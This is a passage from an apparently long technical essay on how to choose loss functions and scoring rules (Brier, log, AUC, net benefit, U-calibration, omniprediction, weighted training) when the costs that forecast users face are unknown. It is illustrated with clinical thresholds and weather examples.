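Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, assumes that a belief is valuable because it helps someone make good decisions. People rarely know every decision they will base on a belief, but they can have expectations about those decisions. They can then score the belief by its expected loss over all of them, and by Schervish's theorem this score is proper. It weights each threshold by the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes.

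The Brier score is exactly right for somebody who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $2, but few people are in that position. For the risk of a house fire, Levinstein thinks the log score fits better, because someone who puts the risk at 1% will pay far more for insurance than someone who puts it at 0.01%. But he would act the same whether he put the risk at one in a million or one in ten million, and the log score gives the thresholds between those two numbers almost as much total weight as those between 1% and 10%. For rain, most of his decisions, such as whether to cancel a picnic, depend on whether the probability is above about a half, so he prefers the spherical score, another proper score, which gives a threshold of 0.5 nearly three times the weight it gives a threshold of 0 or 1.

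The choice of score also affects which evidence is worth collecting. In another of his examples, Alice thinks her team has a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her probability to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. Her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.1875 if she asks about the pitcher and 0.2 if she takes the chance, so by that score she should ask. Her expected log score, where lower is also better, is about 0.56 if she asks and 0.55 if she takes the chance, so by that score she should take the chance.

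Levinstein assumes that neither the belief nor the action affects whether the event happens, which limits the argument for forecasts that can affect the event. For example, a forecast of a bank run may help cause one, and then a forecaster can do harm with an accurate probability.

Other philosophers think accuracy is valuable whether or not anybody acts on it. On the strictest version of this view, only accuracy makes one set of beliefs better than another, apart from practical concerns. Supporters of the view use scoring rules to measure inaccuracy, and some of them argue that one rule is correct for everyone. Pettigrew's (2023) survey of these arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, shows how hard it is to identify that rule. He and Hannes Leitgeb once derived the Brier score from a set of conditions, one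 of which makes inaccuracy depend on straight-line distance from the truth. Pettigrew now concedes that they gave no reason to prefer that distance to the sum of the absolute errors.

Adding up absolute errors gives absurd results. Suppose somebody will draw one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue one. Giving each colour a probability of 1/3 produces a total error of 4/3, while giving every colour a probability of zero produces a total error of 1. Supporters of the accuracy view need to exclude such measures without appealing to decisions. Pettigrew and Robert Williams take their reason from Frank Ramsey, who wrote that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. With two further conditions, Ramsey's idea leads to a whole family of strictly proper scores, but it gives no reason to choose Brier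 over log.

The two views differ most over beliefs that nobody will use. Levinstein gives almost no weight to whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, whereas someone who values accuracy for its own sake has no obvious reason to count that belief for less than a belief about rain. An analyst with unknown users is in a different position, because people will act on the forecasts. An argument that the Brier score is the only correct measure of inaccuracy wouldn't help the user with c = 0.002 whom forecaster A misled. With Levinstein's approach, the analyst at least knows to estimate which thresholds the users are likely to have and how much is at stake for each.

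### The area under the ROC curve

Many researchers measure how well a model ranks cases so that they don't have to choose weights. As a hospital lowers its threshold, it treats more of the ill patients and also more of the healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients treated against the share of healthy patients treated. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

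The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that this measure contains weights after all. For a calibrated model, in the form Flores and colleagues give,

AUC = 1 − (average loss) / (2π(1 − π)),

where π is the share of patients who are ill. The average runs over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and one calibrated model gives half of them a probability of 0.1 and half a probability of 0.5. Its AUC depends on the losses of users with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, in equal shares. A second calibrated model that gives half the patients 0.2 and half 0.4 is judged by users with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4. The hospitals and their costs are the same in both cases, so there is no reason to judge the models by different users.

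Hand objected that the model then determines how bad it is to miss a cancer or release a guilty person. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also calls the resulting distribution of costs undesirable. Hand's replacement, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) places it in the same mathematical family as the Brier and log scores. Hand recommended weights that peak at c = 0.5, which is a poor fit for pneumonia or blood clots because a miss is usually much worse than a needless treatment.

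Ranking is the right thing to measure when the number of places is fixed. Suppose K patients get an intensive-care bed, P patients need one, and T of the beds go to patients who need them. There are then K − T false positives and P − T false negatives, and the total loss is

c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T.

Only T depends on the model, so the best model finds the most patients in need, whatever c is. With a fixed quota, the hospital can therefore choose a model without knowing the costs of errors. Flores and colleagues consider the AUC a reasonable summary when the number of beds varies. It is of little use to a doctor who decides on antibiotics for one patient at a time, because halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but lead the doctor to send home patients who should have been treated.

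### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues' survey of 2,610 papers suggests that few researchers choose a measure with uncertain costs in mind. The papers came from the conferences ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). The team used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, to pick out the papers with binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, and to record which of a fixed list of measures each paper reported. They then ran a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the papers Haiku had picked, and checked a handful themselves.

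Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported the AUC. Fewer than 15% of the papers, and fewer than 5% at ICML, reported proper scores that cover a range of thresholds, such as Brier and log. This is odd, because developers routinely train their models on the log score. They often then choose among the finished models by accuracy.

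Flores and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,610 papers had a binary classifier, and a handful of spot checks would miss many of a language model's errors. But the gaps are wide enough that moderate errors wouldn't close them. The evidence is weaker for their claim that these measures don't match how people will use the models. Sonnet's output suggested that most of the papers concerned decisions about one case at a time, but they left this out of their summary of results because judging it took more complex reasoning than listing measures.

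### Decision curves against the Brier score

Medical statisticians have argued about whether the Brier score is better for doctors than accuracy or the AUC. Many of them use decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit at each threshold c. Net benefit is the number of ill patients treated minus c/(1 − c) times the number of healthy patients treated. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes this multiplier as an exchange rate between benefits and harms. At c = 0.05 it is 1/19, so treating one ill patient makes up for treating 19 healthy ones.

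Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare the Brier score with net benefit on made-up tests for a disease that 20% of patients have. Out of 1,000 patients, a highly sensitive test finds 190 of the 200 ill ones and wrongly flags 400 healthy ones. A highly specific test finds 100 of the ill and wrongly flags 40 healthy patients. For a doctor with c = 0.05, the net benefit is 190 − 400/19, or about 169, for the sensitive test and about 98 for the specific one. If each result is read as a forecast of 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of errors, which is 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score ranks the specific test higher even though it misses half of the ill patients.

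If the analyst replaces each yes-or-no result with the frequency of disease among patients who got that result, the Brier scores fall to 0.139 and 0.117, but their order stays the same. So the crudeness of yes-or-no forecasts doesn't fully explain the order.

Flores and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the scores weight thresholds. At any one threshold, net benefit and the losses in Schervish's formula rank models in the same order. Switching from the specific test to the sensitive one finds 90 more ill patients and flags 360 more healthy ones, which is worthwhile when 90 exceeds 360 × c/(1 − c), that is, when the threshold c is below 0.2. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so 80% of its weight is on users who should prefer the specific test. Hardly any of those users would be doctors looking for a serious disease.

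A measure should be able to reverse its ranking of two tests when the disease becomes more or less common. Assel and colleagues also object that the Brier score does this, but net benefit does it too. With these two tests, a doctor whose threshold is 0.05 is better off with the sensitive one only if more than 5% of patients are ill, since otherwise it produces too many false alarms. The unadjusted Brier score favors the sensitive test only if more than 50% are ill. The two measures therefore disagree when between 5% and 50% of patients are ill, again because of the weight the Brier score gives to high thresholds.

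### Scores for a plausible range

As a remedy, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the losses only over thresholds between two limits, a and b, that experts consider plausible, and setting w(c) to zero outside that range. The analyst raises any forecast below a to a and lowers any forecast above b to b, because differences outside the range don't change anyone's decision. The analyst also changes outcomes of 0 to a and outcomes of 1 to b. The average loss is the difference between the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts and the Brier score of the adjusted outcomes, divided by 2(b − a).

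For example, suppose c ranges from 5% to 20% and a test gives an ill patient a zero probability of illness. Every doctor in the range withholds treatment and loses 1 − c, which averages 0.875. The formula gives the same result: (0.95² − 0.80²) / (2 × 0.15) = 0.875. Flores and colleagues omit the 2 from their printed formula, so the figures in their comparison with Assel's tests are twice the average loss. Their formula for the log version also has the wrong sign and would produce negative losses.

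Neither error changes the rankings in the comparison. With a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18. Lower is better, so the sensitive test is now ahead. Across Assel's eight tests and models, ranking by this score gives nearly the same order as ranking by net benefit at a 5% threshold. The exception is treating everybody, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

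Flores and colleagues also tried the method on real breast cancer data. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but recommended risk thresholds for offering it include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Of four models, the one they had adjusted for decisions near 2% had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A clinic choosing a model for tamoxifen decisions by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the most useful one. The adjusted model would be a bad choice for decisions with much higher thresholds, where its losses rise steeply.

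A plausible range of thresholds can also show which forecaster is better for these users when the Brier and log scores rank them differently. Suppose the event that forecasters A and B predicted is a blood clot, and users' thresholds lie between the 0.3% and 5.4% that Mittman and colleagues calculated for preventive drugs. Over that range, A scores better than B with either score's weights. The full log score favoured B mainly because A misleads users with thresholds below 0.3%, who account for about 86% of A's excess log score, and this range excludes them.

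But the range has to cover everyone who will use the forecasts. If it ran from 1.66% to 3%, A's forecast of 0.01% would score as well as the correct 1%, because everyone in the range would make the same decision with either. The limited Brier score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. If a new user had c = 0.002, A's forecasts would be unsafe for them, but the earlier scores would not show it.

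Someone still has to choose how to weight the thresholds within the range. Zhu, Zheng and Chan suggest weights that peak where experts expect the threshold to be. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can't easily say how quickly the weights should fall away from the peak, and they regard even weights as the least structured choice. But which weights count as even depends on the scale. Spreading the weight evenly over probabilities from 0.1% to 50% puts about 98% of it on thresholds above 1%, while spreading it evenly over the log odds, which leads to the log score, puts only about two thirds there. The choice of scale makes little difference for a narrow range such as 1.66% to 3%, but an analyst who knows almost nothing about the users will need a wide one.

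The Brier score's even weights also assume that an untreated cancer harms every patient equally and that patients differ in how much they mind the treatment, so treating an ill patient who minds it a lot does less good. Net benefit instead counts each ill patient treated as one unit of benefit, and averaging it over thresholds is the same as using the weight 1/(1 − c) at threshold c. Flores and colleagues find the Brier score's assumption more sensible for prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects. The choice seldom matters between thresholds of 5% and 20%, where the weight 1/(1 − c) only rises from 1.05 to 1.25, but at a threshold of 90% the weight is 10.

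An analyst can postpone these choices by looking at each threshold separately. Loveday and colleagues recommend the Murphy diagram, which plots a forecaster's average loss against the user's threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better by every proper score, and the analyst doesn't have to choose weights. Levinstein gives an example in which Carol's forecasts are always 0.8 or 0.2, Bob's are always 0.6 or 0.4, and both are reliable. Carol is at least as good a guide as Bob for every user, because her forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones more sharply.

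The curves for A and B cross at c = 0.01. A hospital that knows its threshold can see from the plot which forecaster to use. A developer who can release only one forecaster's probabilities to hospitals with thresholds above and below 0.01 still has to decide how much weight to give each hospital's losses.

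## Can one model serve every user, with costs applied afterwards?

A developer who cannot decide how to weight the hospitals' losses would not need to if every hospital could safely act on the same forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) works out when this is possible for a forecaster who gives the probability of rain every day. The forecaster knows nothing about the users' losses, and the users trust each forecast and take their Bayes action.

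Here, a user's regret is their total loss from following the forecasts minus their total loss from following a rival who gives the same probability of rain every day, equal to the share of days on which it rains. The rival knows this share in advance but not which days will be rainy. The forecaster succeeds if every user's average regret per day shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

### A good score and a badly served user

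A forecaster can beat a rival on a proper score and still be worse for some users. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, and the forecaster always says either 0% or 100% and is right on 80% of the rainy days and 80% of the dry ones. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of a rival who says 50% every day. A user with c = 0.1 loses 0.1 from a false alarm and 0.9 from a miss. With the rival's forecasts, this user acts every day and loses 0.1 on each dry day, for a total of 50. With the forecaster's, the user has 100 misses and 100 false alarms, and loses 90 + 10 = 100.

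Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has this weakness. The log score is unbounded and gives a wrong forecast of 0% an infinite loss, but it has the same weakness in milder cases. If the forecaster says 1% or 99% and is on the right side 95% of the time, its average log score is 0.24, better than the rival's 0.69. But a user with c = 0.02 loses 25 over the 1,000 days by following the forecaster and only 10 by following the rival.

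The forecasts in the first example do contain useful information. When the forecaster says 0%, it rains on 20% of days, and when the forecaster says 100%, it rains on 80%. If the forecaster said 20% and 80% instead, the user with c = 0.1 would act every day and lose 50, the same as with the rival. The only fault was poor calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues measure by the calibration error

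Cal = Σₚ | p nₚ − mₚ |,

where nₚ is the number of days with forecast p and mₚ is the number of those days on which it rained. The forecasts of 0% and 100% each contribute 100 to this sum, and the corrected forecasts contribute nothing.

Calibration protects every user because it holds separately within each group of days with the same forecast. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, the action a user takes on those days is the best single action for that group. Someone following the rival also takes a single action throughout the group, so they can't do better. The same holds for every other forecast. When calibration is only approximate, no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error, provided each day's utility lies between −1 and 1.

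*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and adds another, "no surprises", which means that users lose on average what they expected to lose. A user with c = 0.1 who acts on a forecast of 20% expects to lose 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 a day, and if the forecasts are calibrated, that is their average loss. The user can therefore budget for errors as well as choose between actions.

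### Serving every user without full calibration

Calibration is stricter than these users need. Suppose a forecaster says 50% every day and it rains on half of the days. If each forecast were slightly closer to that day's outcome, by a different amount each day, such as 50.01% on one rainy day and 49.97% on one dry day, no user would do worse. But each forecast value would then appear only once and miss the outcome by almost 0.5, so the calibration error would rise from zero to nearly 0.5 per day.

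Calibration is also slow to achieve when the outcomes follow no pattern the forecaster can rely on. Theorists model this with an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and fixes the outcomes in advance. In 2023 the best methods known to Kleinberg and colleagues kept the calibration error over T days to about T^(2/3), and Qiao and Valiant had proved that no method can guarantee less than about T^0.528. Regret for one known loss function can be kept to about the square root of T. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, the three bounds are 10,000, about 1,470 and 1,000.

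Kleinberg and colleagues found a method that achieves the square-root rate for all users at once. They define the U-calibration error as the largest regret that any user with bounded losses could have. To bound this error, it is enough to check users with a single threshold, because every other user's loss function is a weighted average of theirs, as in Schervish's theorem. For example, a walker who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 30% and stays at home when it is above 70% has the combined losses of a user with c = 0.3 and one with c = 0.7, apart from a term that the forecast can't affect.

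Kleinberg and colleagues call the single-threshold losses V-shaped scoring rules, because the graph of the expected loss against the forecast is an upside-down V with its point at the threshold. The worst regret over all bounded losses is at most twice the worst regret over these rules, so a forecaster with low regret at every threshold also has low regret for users with any other bounded loss.

Their method draws each forecast at random from a distribution centred on the past frequency of rain. Suppose the forecaster plans for 10,000 days, and it has rained on 40% of the first 100. A user with a threshold of 0.5 then has a 55% chance of getting a forecast below it. If the frequency is still 40% after 5,000 days, that chance is above 99.99%. The distribution makes each single-threshold user act with exactly the probability that Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, would have chosen using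 that user's losses. Hedge picks actions at random, giving higher probability to those that have done well so far, and its regret grows like the square root of the number of days. One stream of forecasts can therefore replace a separate algorithm for every user.

The randomness is necessary because an adversary who could predict the forecasts would make the day dry whenever the forecast was 50% or more and wet whenever it was lower. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would then be wrong every day.

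Under the Brier score, the 2023 method can do much worse than simply forecasting the past frequency, as Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*. Forecasting the past frequency gives a regret that grows like the logarithm of T, which over a million days is about 14 instead of 1,000, again without constants. The 2023 method does worse because it is too noisy early on. Even if it never rains, it forecasts 100% with a probability of at least 12% on each of roughly the first √T days. Frongillo and colleagues instead add noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They get the logarithmic rate for smooth losses such as the Brier score and keep roughly the square-root rate for all other bounded losses.

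All these results compare the forecaster with a weak benchmark. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of 500 days of rain followed by 500 dry days, with a forecaster who always reports the frequency of rain so far. The forecast is 100% for the first half and then falls gradually to 50%. In the limit of a long record, no user does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%. But a user with c = 0.4 would act on all 1,000 days, including 500 consecutive dry ones, and would have good reason to complain.

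Full calibration gives a stronger assurance, because no user can then gain from a fixed change of habit, such as staying at home whenever the forecast would have sent them out. For any badly miscalibrated record, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a user who could gain from such a change. They think this matters most when the events depend on an opponent who can exploit the user's habits, and less for the weather. Frongillo and colleagues credit Hu and Wu with a 2024 method for two-outcome events that meets the stronger standard for all users at close to the square-root rate.

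### Three outcomes

With more than two outcomes, checking the forecasts for each outcome separately no longer protects the users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated using dry weather, rain and snow. Each occurs on a third of the days. Whenever the forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 2/3, it is dry two-thirds of the time, and every other forecast for a single kind of weather is equally reliable.

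On one day in nine, however, the full forecast is 2/3 for dry weather, 1/3 for rain and 0 for snow, and it rains on all of those days. In the separate records, other days with a different full forecast offset this error. Suppose going out gives a user a utility of 5 in dry weather, 3 in rain and 0 in snow, while staying in gives 3, 6 and 5. Under that forecast, the expected utility is 4.33 for going out and 4 for staying in. The user therefore goes out in the rain and gets 3 instead of 6, and would have done better by staying in every day.

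Checking the full forecasts together solves the problem, but there are far more of them to check. The calibration methods that Kleinberg and colleagues cite have an error of about T^(K/(K+1)) for K outcomes, which is about 32,000 for three outcomes and a million days. Methods that bound each user's expected regret directly can achieve a much lower rate. Frongillo and colleagues put the best worst-case rate at √(KT), or about 1,700 in the same example, and credit the result to a 2024 paper by Luo and others. This guarantee is slightly weaker than a bound on the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst. Thresholds also have no simple replacement. For four or more outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no smooth family of losses with a fixed number of parameters can generate all the others as weighted averages.

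### When a simple rule beats a calibrated forecast

Beating a constant forecast is not enough to make a model useful, because a doctor knows more about a patient than the overall frequency of pneumonia. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a probability of 20%, and 200 of them have pneumonia, so the model is calibrated. Half of these patients smoke, and 35% of the smokers have pneumonia, against 5% of the others. With c = 0.1, a doctor who follows the model treats everyone and loses 800 × 0.1 = 80, while a doctor who ignores it and treats only the smokers loses 325 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.9 = 55.

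In 2022 Parikshit Gopalan and others introduced the omnipredictor to rule out such cases. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define it for a family of loss functions L, a comparison class H of rules such as "treat the smokers", and a margin ε. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε.

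Here x is what the model knows about a patient, y is whether the patient is ill, and k turns a probability into the action with the lowest expected loss under ℓ. Applying k requires no further data or training, so each hospital can apply its own costs to the same forecasts. Its average loss will exceed that of the best rule in H by at most ε.

The true probability for each patient would satisfy the definition for any L and H, but no one can learn it from a limited set of records. Gopalan and others showed in 2022 that a learnable property called multicalibration is enough for every convex loss with a limited slope. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as smokers, people over 65 and people with a fever. It could not give all 1,000 patients a probability of 20%, because that figure is wrong for smokers. If the model is calibrated within every group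 that the rules in H pick out, knowing that a patient belongs to one of those groups adds nothing to the forecast. A rule that relies on the groups therefore has no advantage.

A later proof, which Okoroafor and colleagues build on, makes the reasoning more exact. It uses a second, simulated set of patients with the same features, whose illnesses a computer draws at random using the model's probabilities. For these patients the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat acting on them. The result carries over to real patients under two conditions. Acting on the forecasts must lead to nearly the same average loss for real and simulated patients, which calibration ensures. The same must be true of each rule in H, which holds if the model's errors are almost uncorrelated with the rules' decisions, a condition called multiaccuracy. If each of these differences in average loss is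 at most ε, no rule in H can beat the forecasts by more than 2ε.

Until recently, training an omnipredictor took far more data than training on one known loss. The data needed grew like 1/ε¹⁰ for the best earlier procedure, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is ten billion patients instead of a hundred. Okoroafor and colleagues reduce the requirement to nearly that of a single loss by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition. For any threshold, the errors must nearly cancel among all the forecasts above it, and among all those below it. This is enough because a user with one threshold treats all the forecasts on the same side of it alike.

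Their predictor combines many simple rules like those in H and picks among them partly at random, so it isn't a simple rule itself. A hospital that can only use a short checklist therefore can't assume that one checklist will do as well for every threshold.

### Checking and repairing a finished model

A hospital that buys a model also needs to check how far it can trust the forecasts. The natural measure is the most any user could gain by relabelling them, for instance by reading every 10% as 20%. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show that no finite sample is enough to estimate this gain if all relabellings are allowed. Forecasts with many decimal places may each appear only once, and one patient's outcome can't show whether 10.37% was right.

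The task becomes feasible if the relabelling must keep the forecasts in the same order. Isotonic regression, a standard repair, does this by sorting the patients by forecast and merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. If equal-sized groups with forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% have pneumonia rates of 15%, 40% and 30%, their new forecasts are 15%, 35% and 35%. The 2025 paper proves that this repair does nearly as well as the best order-preserving relabelling for every proper loss at once, so a hospital can use it without first deciding the costs of its errors.

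Another option is "smooth" calibration, a measure that tiny changes in the forecasts hardly affect. It is easy to estimate, but Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that it doesn't protect users by itself. Suppose a model says 49.9% whenever the event is going to happen and 50.1% whenever it isn't, and each case is equally common. The smooth calibration error is close to zero because the measure hardly distinguishes 49.9% from 50.1%, but a user with a threshold of 50% is wrong every time.

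Adding random noise to the forecasts limits the damage. With noise of up to five percentage points either way, the user in the example is right about 49% of the time, which is almost as good as guessing. The 2026 paper proves a general guarantee of this kind, but only against rivals whose forecasts also have noise added. A rival who reversed the forecasts would always be right without noise, but only about 51% of the time with it.

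### What the guarantees assume

Because the theory scales losses so that the largest is about 1, an omnipredictor's guarantee can be too weak for users with very low thresholds. On that scale, treating everybody gives a doctor with c = 0.01 a loss of at most 0.01 per patient. An omnipredictor with a margin of ε = 0.01 could do worse than the best rule by that same amount, so its guarantee is almost useless to this doctor. For someone with c = 0.5, the same margin would be quite small. A developer who expects users with very low thresholds needs a much smaller ε, and therefore much more data.

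The comparison class H also limits the guarantee. If H contains no rule about kidney disease, the forecasts may be badly wrong for kidney patients, and a doctor who knows this could do better without the model. The definition assumes the loss depends only on the action and the outcome, so it doesn't cover a drug that is more dangerous for some patients than for others.

The results for omnipredictors and for finished models also assume that new patients come from the same population as the old ones and that users take the forecasts at face value. They give no guarantee to a doctor who halves every probability because she thinks the forecasts are too high. They also don't cover an agent whose actions change the situations it will face next, and it is harder to put off choosing a reward for such an agent.

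### Training a network with the costs left out

Neural networks are rarely proven to be multicalibrated, so the case for applying costs after training also needs experimental evidence. Many developers instead build the costs into training. If a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they make each pneumonia image count 99 times as much in the loss. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps.

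For chest X-rays they used a public collection of 112,120 images and kept the 91,324 with a single label, which was either one of fourteen conditions or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network on 70% of these. One version used weighted training, with the log score for one chosen condition multiplied by 99 relative to the rest. The other used the ordinary log score and applied the weights to the finished forecasts. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the adjustment turns a probability q into

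99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The adjustment turns a forecast of 1% into 50%, so choosing the more probable diagnosis afterwards is the same as applying a threshold of 0.01 to the original forecast. The researchers repeated the comparison for four conditions, and once more with weights that made up for the rarity of each condition. They also fine-tuned an image-recognition transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small pictures, giving the extra weight to the class that was hardest to recognise. They trained every version five times.

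The table gives averages on test images. Lower weighted loss is better. Classification utility weights each correct answer by the weight of its class, so higher is better.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
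| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All conditions, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training without the weights and applying the costs afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every case than training on the weighted loss itself, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with costs applied afterwards was better than the best run with weighted training. Without the adjustment for costs, the unweighted forecasts did worse than weighted training.

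The effect on decisions was much smaller. For two of the four lung and heart conditions, the average utility was the same to three decimal places. The pneumonia result also depends on few patients. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and if the test set had the same share, it contained about 55 such images. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that single images of a rare, heavily weighted class can strongly influence the utility.

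Most of these tasks also involve more than two classes. Earlier work by three of the same researchers, on distinguishing pneumonia from everything else, found effects that were statistically significant but economically small. For a doctor who only has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics, the experiments are good evidence that weighted training is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it does much harm.

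### Why weighting might hurt

Autor and colleagues explain the result with an economic model in which a network must learn how probable each diagnosis is and then choose an output based on what it has learned. The weights lead it to choose the right output but can reduce the reward for learning. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output is 97.7% for a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 30%, and 99.3% for one whose probability is 60%. Training does little to make the network distinguish between these patients, because a high output for both scores well.

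That argument is correct, but a user with c = 0.01 would treat both patients anyway. This user needs a network that can distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 1.8% risk, and the weights shift the reward towards that task. Under the ordinary log score, splitting a group with a 45% risk into halves at 30% and 60% improves the average score about 12 times as much as splitting a group with a 1% risk into halves at 0.2% and 1.8%. Under the 99-to-1 weights, the first split improves the score only half as much as the second. Autor and colleagues also note that the weighted incentive to learn is stronger at extreme probabilities. So the weakened incentive alone doesn't show why the weighted network should serve this user worse.

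Other explanations are possible. The visual features that separate a 30% risk from a 60% risk may also help to tell low risks apart, in which case learning both distinctions would make a network better at each. Weighting also makes training depend heavily on a few images. About 190 pneumonia images would have carried nearly a quarter of the total weight, and a network can memorise that many. The weighted network could therefore have fitted its training images well and still done worse on the new images used in the comparison.

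Autor and colleagues consider a similar statistical explanation, that weighting simply makes estimates less precise. They object that, if this were right, unweighted training should score better even without the adjustment. But unadjusted forecasts are the wrong outputs for a weighted loss, however much the network has learned, so their poor score doesn't rule this explanation out. The experiments show that the weights did harm, but the reason is less clear.

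### Where a small model puts its errors

The costs of errors should be included in training when a model is too simple to fit every patient. Such a model will make errors on some patients, and the loss function determines which ones.

Suppose a clinic needs a one-question checklist that divides patients into two groups by age. There are 1,000 young patients with a 0.1% risk of pneumonia, 1,000 middle-aged ones with a 4% risk and 1,000 old ones with a 30% risk. The checklist can separate either the young or the old from everybody else. Training on the Brier score or the ordinary log score separates the old, because the gap between 4% and 30% is much larger than the gap between 0.1% and 4%. The checklist then forecasts a 2.05% risk for both the young and the middle-aged, and a 30% risk for the old.

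Both forecasts are calibrated, but a doctor with c = 0.01 will treat all 3,000 patients. Among the young, that is 999 needless treatments to catch one case. Because this doctor counts a missed case as 99 times as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor ends up 900 units worse off than if the young had gone untreated. No later adjustment can help, because the young and the middle-aged have the same forecast. If the clinic gives the pneumonia cases 99 times the weight during training, separating the young gives a slightly better log score, and the doctor correctly treats only the other two groups.

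A doctor with c = 0.1 ends up 600 units worse off with the weighted checklist than with the unweighted one. Even after the weighted checklist's outputs are converted back to ordinary probabilities, it gives middle-aged and old patients the same probability, 17%, so this doctor treats 960 healthy middle-aged patients to catch 40 cases. Neither checklist works for both doctors, but a model with two questions could give all three groups their correct probabilities and work for everyone.

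In online advertising, the costs of errors are known well enough to use in training. A platform that charges for clicks has to predict how likely people are to click on each advertisement. If an advertiser pays $1 per click and the true probability is 2%, showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents. An error in the prediction costs money only if it changes which advertisement wins the space. If the best rival is usually worth between 1 and 3 cents, predicting 0.5% instead of 2% can change the winner, but predicting 20% instead of 30% rarely will. Autor and colleagues cite work by Hummel and McAfee (2017), who use the economics of these auctions to choose among proper scoring rules. With a proper score built from the rivals' bids, a model that can learn the true probabilities will still learn them in principle, and a simpler model will make its errors where they affect few auctions.

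Some researchers go further and train a model directly on the losses from the decisions it leads to, which is called decision-focused learning or "predict-and-optimize". This is difficult partly because a small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the decision, so the loss often doesn't show which way to adjust the model. According to Autor and colleagues, a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and others found that using the costs when making the decision matters more than also using them in training. Elkan had guessed in 2001 that adding them to training would make little difference.

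A developer with a large network and many unknown buyers therefore does best to train on an ordinary proper score, check the calibration within important groups of patients, and let each hospital apply its own c. A clinic that knows its threshold and must use a short checklist should train for that threshold. In the cases in between, the choice depends on more than the model's size, because a large network with little data may also fail to distinguish the patients who matter most to a particular user. A hospital in that position can train both versions and compare their losses at its own threshold on patients not used to train either. If it has already bought a weighted model, it can reverse the adjustment formula, which turns an output of 50% under 99-to-1 weights back into a probability of 1%. It can then use the probabilities with a different c, but it can't recover distinctions between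 patients that the model never learned.

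## Can a default loss function be justified without knowing its use?

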